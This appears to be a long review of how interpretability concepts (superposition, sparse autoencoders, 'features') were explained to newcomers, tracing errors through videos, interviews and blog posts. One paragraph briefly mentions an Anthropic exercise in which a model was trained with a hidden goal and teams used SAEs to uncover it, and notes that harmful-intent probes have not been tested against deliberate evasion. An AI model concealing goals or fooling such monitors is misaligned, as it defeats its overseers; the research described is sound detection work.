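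Supporters of SAEs answer that these tests measure the wrong thing. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) accepts that SAEs may be worse when researchers already know which concept they want, because the researchers can then collect examples and train a probe. It argues that SAEs are useful for suggesting concepts nobody thought to look for, such as an unexpected pattern in medical data that predicts a patient's health. Smith and colleagues had a small success of this kind when SAE directions revealed that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, for example in whether they ended with a bracket. They corrected the data before running the comparison.

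This defence doesn't require the list of features to be true, because a researcher who gets a good idea from a direction can test that idea by other means. It then doesn't matter much whether another random seed would have produced the same direction. But an argument that a model is safe because nobody found a dangerous feature in it depends on the list being complete.

### What Nanda told 80,000 Hours

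Rob Wiblin, who had heard from Olah in 2021 that a feature was usually a neuron, interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours in July 2025. Nanda described his change of mind as going "from idealistic ambition to optimistic pragmatism". In 2023 he had hoped for quick progress on superposition. He now said that the hope of fully understanding a model hadn't worked out, but he still considered partial understanding very useful.

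He was unusually clear about what an SAE is trained to find. Researchers wanted interpretable concepts, he said, "but what does that even mean, man?" Sparsity has a precise mathematical definition, so they trained for that and hoped the results would be interpretable, which he called "a very important and weird logical leap". The short accounts he and Bricken gave in 2024 had mostly gone from the sparsity penalty to clean features without mentioning this leap.

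Nanda used absorption to show that a direction found by an SAE may not match a concept. An SAE can end up with a direction for words that start with E, except for "elephant" and perhaps ten others. Nanda said that this "is not a concept, but it is a direction". He also mentioned a newer design called the Matryoshka SAE, which limits how sparse the SAE can be and substantially reduces the problem.

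Absorption affects facts about people too. A large SAE may have separate directions for Einstein and Feynman, each of which also encodes that the person is a male scientist. A researcher checking whether the model represents someone as male may then find only "Einstein" active. Wiblin took this to mean that SAEs produce directions that aren't really in the model. Nanda replied that the problem he had described was "not that bad" and that researchers could work around it.

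He also complained that SAE directions are imprecise and that many concepts are missing. He said the largest SAE he had seen had about 12 million or 16 million concepts. The lower figure fits Anthropic's largest SAE from 2024, not counting the directions that never activated.

Nanda thought SAEs had done best when researchers didn't know what they were looking for. Researchers at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked several teams to find it. Some teams could use an SAE, and one of those won easily. SAEs also did well at suggesting why people click on some headlines more than others. For detecting harmful requests, he preferred probes. Wiblin had read that they detected harmful intent 99.9% of the time, and Nanda warned that this figure would impress people more than it should, because nobody had yet seriously tried to fool the probes.

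In the interview, Nanda was less careful about why neurons look mixed. He asked listeners to imagine a two-dimensional space whose meaningful directions are the two diagonals, which illustrates rotated features without superposition. He then described interference between the direction for refusal and another direction not quite perpendicular to it. Earlier, he had said that models compress millions of concepts into perhaps 10,000 numbers. Listeners heard all the parts of the explanation but could easily have missed that a rotation doesn't remove interference.

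Nanda also still talked as if a true list existed, saying that researchers would only ever get "noisy partial approximations to that list". In a post four months earlier, his own team had gone further and questioned whether there was anything to approximate. He came closest to this doubt when discussing harmful intent, where he said that the SAE might have been right and the model might not have been thinking about that concept at all. He remained confident in one part of the older view, that models tend to represent concepts linearly, and expected this to remain true even if companies changed how they build models.

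That December, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk published by FAR.AI, Nanda (2025) said his team had stopped pursuing a complete understanding of models. According to FAR.AI's summary, he wanted researchers to test their methods on tasks with measurable results. A method can pass such a test even if researchers haven't decided what a feature is.

### Several meanings of one word

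Some of the disagreement about true features arises because researchers use the word "feature" for different things. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four: neurons, directions in activation space, entries in an SAE's list, and nodes in a circuit (a part of the network that produces some behaviour). Researchers can change any of these inside the model and observe the effect. But two people who use the word differently can agree about an experiment and still disagree about how many features it found.

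*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) borrows philosophers' distinction between the vehicle of a representation, which is the part of the system that carries the information, and its content, which is what the information is about. The toy model's features were content, while an SAE's directions are vehicles. Much of the evidence against a true list of features concerns vehicles, and two SAEs could divide the same information differently. Whether a model represents the days of the week is a separate question from which directions an SAE uses for them.

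"True features" could also mean features that all models share. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) distinguishes a strong version of this idea, in which every model converges on the same fundamental units, from a weak one, in which models with similar tasks, data and designs end up with similar features. Experiments with different seeds don't test either version directly, because the SAEs are all trained on a single model.

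The definition by Barez and colleagues calls for a geometric structure that predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. It doesn't assume that there is a true list of features. They add that such a structure may be only one of several ways the model represents the concept. Their example is refusal, which Nanda had described to Wiblin as having a single direction. Researchers can use that direction to make a model refuse more or less often, but this doesn't show that it is the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one.

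## What newcomers took from the explainers

Researchers who use the word "feature" loosely usually know which experiment they have in mind, but newcomers have only the picture they got from a video or interview. The table compares five explainers that reached people outside the field between September 2023 and December 2024.

| Explainer | What a feature is | Superposition | Sparse autoencoders |
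|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda, September 2023 | A property such as "this text is in English", with its own direction | Depends on rare features; causes two kinds of interference; room grows exponentially | Published shortly before Anthropic's first SAE paper |
| Bricken, March 2024 | A direction, then a hidden variable with causal influence | Depends on sparse data; makes representations noisy; more features "than it has parameters" | Give "very clean features" |
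| Sanderson, August 2024 | Shown only by example, such as the first name Michael | Tolerates "some noise"; room grows exponentially | Try to extract "what the true features are" |
| Olah, November 2024 | An "idealized" neuron | Works because most concepts are absent from most text | May never show much of what is there |
| Welch Labs, December 2024 | A concept that researchers can extract and turn up or down | Explains mixed neurons, in under half a minute | Leave many features unextracted |

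Nanda, Bricken and Olah all said that packing features together depends on the features being rare. Sanderson left this condition out of both the video and the written lesson. He mentioned noise but didn't say when a model can tolerate it.

A year before Sanderson, Nanda had also said, on The Inside View, that exponentially many directions fit if their dot products can be as high as 0.1. That allows angles down to about 84 degrees, a much looser limit than the 89 degrees in Sanderson's video. Nanda also gave separate names to storing features and computing them, while Sanderson applied the same count of directions to the vectors between layers and to the neurons inside the MLP block.

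The explainers' most common simplification is in their examples. They use things people already have names for, such as the Eiffel Tower, Michael Jordan and Italy, and give each one a single direction. A listener could easily conclude that a model contains a long list of such things. Olah and Bricken both mentioned features that might need a curve or surface of directions, but only briefly in hours-long conversations.

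### Retellings of the Michael Jordan lesson

Sanderson's lesson is the easiest of the five to trace, because some of the video's wording and numbers differ from those in the written version.

The study notes called *Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma* link to the video at 18:45, just after Sanderson suggests angles between 89 and 91 degrees. The writer kept that range, the exponential growth and a program with the faulty cost function, and added that the result is "useful for LLM in storing ideas". The notes leave out noise, the need for rare features and Sanderson's later correction, but they state the lemma properly. Sanderson names the lemma without stating it, so the writer must have found the statement elsewhere.

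*Superposition*, a page of Japanese notes, follows the same passage almost sentence by sentence and also links to a video. The writer starts from a puzzle about Word2Vec, an older system that turns words into vectors of at most about 300 numbers. If each number measured one property, such as how fruit-like or divine something is, the system could describe only 300 properties, which the writer finds a bit feeble. The notes keep the noise and present superposition as a hypothesis, but repeat the 89-to-91-degree range without the correction.

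*I want to give you headache*, the post that gives GPT-2 room for 662,000 ideas, doesn't name a video, but it seems to draw on Sanderson's video rather than the written lesson. It contains the phrase "the number of vectors you can cram into a space", which he says in the video, while the written lesson has "can be crammed". The figure of 662,000 also requires a tolerance of one degree, as in the video. With the written lesson's five degrees, the post's mistaken formula would have given about 10²⁹ ideas.

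The lemma is a fact about high-dimensional spaces, and it doesn't determine whether a model uses the room they offer. That post treats it as a property that a model could avoid having, though the model could then store only 768 ideas. The writer also notes that neurons can respond to several things even without superposition. Sanderson doesn't cover this, so the writer, who describes interpretability as a research interest, had clearly learned from other sources as well.

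The fullest retelling, *Understanding How Large Language Models Store Facts* (Onepagecode, 2024), appeared five weeks after the lesson. It opens with the same unfinished sentence about Michael Jordan and goes through the same steps, again without naming the video. It also uses the same phrase about cramming vectors into a space, and it describes vectors that "imbibe richer meanings", which is close to a line that Sanderson speaks but that isn't in the written lesson.

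The newsletter leaves out the noise, the range of angles and the need for rare features. It also leaves out the bias of −1, which the example needs to work. According to Onepagecode, the activation function ensures that the neuron is active only when both names are present, but without the bias, a ReLU neuron is also active when only one name matches.

The newsletter also presents superposition with more certainty than its apparent source. Sanderson called superposition a hypothesis and said that a model *might* benefit from nearly perpendicular directions. The newsletter states as fact that superposition lets language models store exponentially more features than they have dimensions, "without requiring an impractical number of parameters". Sanderson's count doesn't show whether superposition saves parameters. The newsletter describes sparse autoencoders more cautiously, as an attempt to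 separate the features.

The influence of the interviews is harder to trace, since they have fewer distinctive numbers to copy. One listener, commenting on the Dwarkesh Podcast page, connected Bricken's explanation to the brain. The listener had corresponded with the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, who assumed that any one neuron takes part in many patterns of perception and movement. This is a reasonable comparison with mixed neurons, but it doesn't show superposition, which would require the brain to represent more features than it has neurons. The listener treated the two ideas as much the same, as speakers in the interviews often did.

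### Learners who worked from the papers

Some newcomers made similar mistakes with no sign that they had watched the videos. In the online Conf42 talk *Superposition in LLM Feature Representations* (2024), a software practitioner, Bolu, explains the subject from research papers. He keeps several points that are missing from Sanderson's lesson, including that superposition needs rare features and that some features matter more than others.

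Bolu also explains that a list of numbers doesn't have to be a linear representation. A network could store how red and how blue something is in different decimal places of one number, so that 0.3 and 0.7 become 0.37. Reading them back would require rounding, which is not a linear operation. He presents linearity as a hypothesis with some evidence behind it, and admits that researchers have reason to want it to be true because it would make their work easier.

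His account of sparse autoencoders is weaker. He says that researchers extracted "way over 100,000 reasonable features" from a network with 512 neurons. This figure seems to be the number of directions in the largest autoencoder that Bricken and colleagues trained, a number they chose before training, rather than a count of separate features.

The talk's description invites people into "the quantum realm of LLMs", although Bolu explains superposition with ordinary vectors. The name seems to encourage confusion with quantum mechanics. A Hacker News commenter complained of repeatedly hearing people call language models quantum because of the word "superposition".

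DadOps' *Sparse Autoencoders from Scratch* goes further than Bricken's "very clean features". It promises readers that each active dimension of a sparse autoencoder "represents one clean, interpretable concept". The tutorial cites papers by Anthropic and OpenAI, and it explains both sparsity and interference correctly. Its three programs show less than it claims:

- The first program squeezes five features into two dimensions, but without a ReLU. In the experiments by Elhage and colleagues, a network like this kept only the most important features. The tutorial reports that both neurons respond to several features, but this could come from a rotation, or from random starting weights that a short training run didn't remove.
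- The second program trains an autoencoder with 32 directions on eight known features in four dimensions, then looks for the closest direction to each feature. Even 32 random directions would usually include one with a cosine of about 0.93 to any given feature, so a close match is weak evidence that training found it.
- The third program separates mixed neurons in a small classifier. The classifier has 16 neurons and only eight classes, so it has enough neurons to give each class two of its own. Mixed neurons in this network are no sign that it ran out of room.

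A reader could run all three programs and learn the right vocabulary without seeing superposition. Near the end, DadOps does caution that nobody knows how many features are missing.

The software engineer Sean Goedecke came away from Anthropic's papers with a different picture. In *AI interpretability is further along than I thought*, he describes a feature as a set of neurons that fire together when the model deals with some concept. This is easier to imagine than a direction, and close to Nanda's example of 50 neurons for one person, but it leaves out how active each neuron is relative to the others. Suppose one feature has the direction (0.8, 0.6) and another (0.6, 0.8). Both use the same two neurons, so as sets they are identical, although a model can distinguish them by which neuron is more active.

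Goedecke also writes that Anthropic's 2022 paper showed that models use superposition, though the paper showed this for small networks trained on artificial data. But he is careful about labels, which he calls human guesses that may miss finer distinctions the model makes.

### Learners who checked the claims

Other newcomers worked through the ideas for themselves. One had struggled to see what interference looked like when reading the original article, so they wrote a LessWrong post, *Toy Models of Superposition: Simplified by Hand*, that goes through the numbers step by step for three features in two dimensions.

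One arrangement gives the first feature its own axis and puts the other two at opposite ends of the second axis. As with the toy model's two features on one axis, the ReLU recovers either of these two perfectly when the other is absent, but they partly cancel when both are present.

Unlike Sanderson's viewers, readers of the post therefore see why it matters that features seldom occur together. But the post also says that superposition doesn't require a ReLU. That is true of directions written down by hand, but not of the directions the toy model learned in training.

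The last worked answer contains an error. It puts the first two features on one axis and uses the input (0.4, 0.1, 0.7). The reconstruction should be (0.3, −0.3, 0.7), but the post gives the middle value as −0.7 because one entry of the matrix is in the wrong row. The offset for the second feature should therefore be 0.4 instead of 0.8. The writer points out that an offset chosen to fit one input wouldn't work for others anyway.

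Simon Says' *Almost Orthogonal Vectors* (2025) gives two arguments for the exponential claim. The blogger had seen the claim in a machine-learning paper that cited Elhage and colleagues, who explained it only with a short remark and a pointer to the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma. He wanted to fill in the missing steps.

The first uses the lemma to compare the angle between two vectors before and after the map to fewer dimensions. His inequality says that the new cosine lies between two multiples of the old one. If the original vectors are perpendicular, the old cosine is zero, so the new one would have to be zero as well. A small space could then hold any number of exactly perpendicular directions, which is impossible. The correct limit for perpendicular vectors of equal length is

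|cos θ′| ≤ 2δ / (1 − δ)

where θ′ is the new angle and δ is the distortion that the lemma allows. The angles can move a little away from 90 degrees, which is all the argument needs.

In his second, more intuitive argument, he chooses directions one at a time, the method that guaranteed the most directions at 85 degrees in GPT-3's space. He pictures each choice as shading the part of a sphere it rules out. In high dimensions, nearly all of the sphere's area lies close to the equator, so each choice shades only a tiny part.

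The calculation behind this also has a gap. To show that the shaded part is tiny, Simon Says replaces sin θ with θ, which can be greater than 1, so its high powers can grow instead of shrinking. Replacing sin θ with cos ε, its largest value in the shaded region, repairs the proof, because powers of cos ε shrink exponentially. Here ε is the allowed departure from a right angle. His picture and conclusion were right, even though neither proof works as written.

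The lawrenceyan discussion on Hacker News contains a quicker correction. A commenter guessed that 12,000 dimensions could hold 12,000 factorial concepts, meaning the product of every whole number up to 12,000. Another pointed out that this counts different orderings of the same dimensions. The first commenter agreed and changed the figure to 2 to the power 12,000, one for each way of choosing some of the dimensions. That figure is still a count of possible patterns, like the 1,024 settings of ten light switches, and not of the features a model can read separately.

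In the article under discussion, Nick Yoder concluded that current models have more than enough dimensions for human knowledge. Another commenter doubted this, arguing that models also have to preserve how similar related ideas are, and that a count of nearly perpendicular directions doesn't measure that.

### A complaint about the word "feature"

In the same 2025 thread, a commenter called adroniser blamed Anthropic's research articles for the field's loose language. The commenter complained that *Toy Models of Superposition* discusses features at length "without a concrete definition of a feature", and said that newcomers learn about the field from such articles "and then they adopt a similarly sloppy style in discussion".

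This is one anonymous opinion, and adroniser gave no examples of newcomers who had done so. It is also a little unfair to the article, which discusses three definitions and explains why it doesn't settle on one. But the complaint fits some of what learners wrote. Goedecke's sets of neurons, DadOps' clean concepts and Bolu's 100,000 features are different things with the same name, and all of them came from written research. If adroniser is right, newcomers would have picked up the loose usage even without the videos.

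### Separating the videos from the papers

The traces show that the videos influenced some people. The study notes link to Sanderson's video, and the headache post and the newsletter share wording with it. The clearest case is Yoder's article, which grew out of Sanderson's faulty demonstration and received 94 comments on Hacker News.

A handful of posts can't show how common a belief is among the audience, because most viewers never publish notes and those who do may not be typical. A search for copied phrases also finds the people who stayed closest to the source and misses anyone who understood the lesson well enough to put it in their own words.

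Many of the ideas were also available elsewhere. Elhage and colleagues had published the exponential claim in 2022, and Simon Says came across it in a paper. A Hacker News commenter traced the lemma's use in this area back to work by Chris Eliasmith more than a decade earlier. Bricken and colleagues had written about extracting "interpretable features" five months before Bricken described them to Patel. Sanderson ends his lesson with links to Anthropic's articles, so some of his viewers will have read those too.

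It is unclear whether introductory AI safety courses assign any of the five explainers. Most of the recommendations that can be traced are for other material. In an interview published on 21 September 2023, which a podcast directory lists as *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability, superposition and grokking*, Nanda recommended that newcomers use his own written guide and Callum McDougall's coding exercises for the training programme ARENA. He also said that people recommended watching his first walkthrough after reading the paper. Bau Lab's *Geometry of Distributed Representations* uses the 2022 article to explain superposition and compares it with a second paper that reaches a very different answer.

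Nobody seems to have surveyed what newcomers believe about superposition or studied their misconceptions. A fairly small experiment could help. Researchers could recruit people who know roughly what a transformer is and randomly assign them to spend the same amount of time on one of four sources: Sanderson's original video, his corrected written lesson, the opening of *Toy Models of Superposition*, or, as a control, his earlier chapter on attention. Everyone would then answer questions on which the sources differ.

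| Question | Video | Corrected lesson | 2022 article | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can 10,000 directions in 100 dimensions all be 89 to 91 degrees apart? | Suggests yes | Suggests no | Gives no figure | No |
| Does superposition help if features are nearly always active? | Doesn't say | Doesn't say | No | No |
| Would two SAEs trained on the same data find the same features? | "True features" suggests yes | "True features" suggests yes | Doesn't say | Only partly |

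If the video causes the false belief about 10,000 directions, its viewers should give that answer more often than the other three groups. If they don't learn that features must be rare, they should do about as badly as the control group on the second question, while readers of the article do better. The researchers would need about 93 people in each group, or roughly 370 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a group in which 30% of people give an answer and one in which 50% do. Asking the same questions a month later would show which ideas people remembered.

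An easier check would be to compare what learners wrote before and after 31 August 2024, when Sanderson published the lesson. Mentions of the one-degree range and the 10,000 vectors in 100 dimensions should be rare before that date, and a sudden rise afterwards would suggest that learners got them from the video. This wouldn't work for the general claim that the number of directions grows exponentially, because learners could have taken that from either source.
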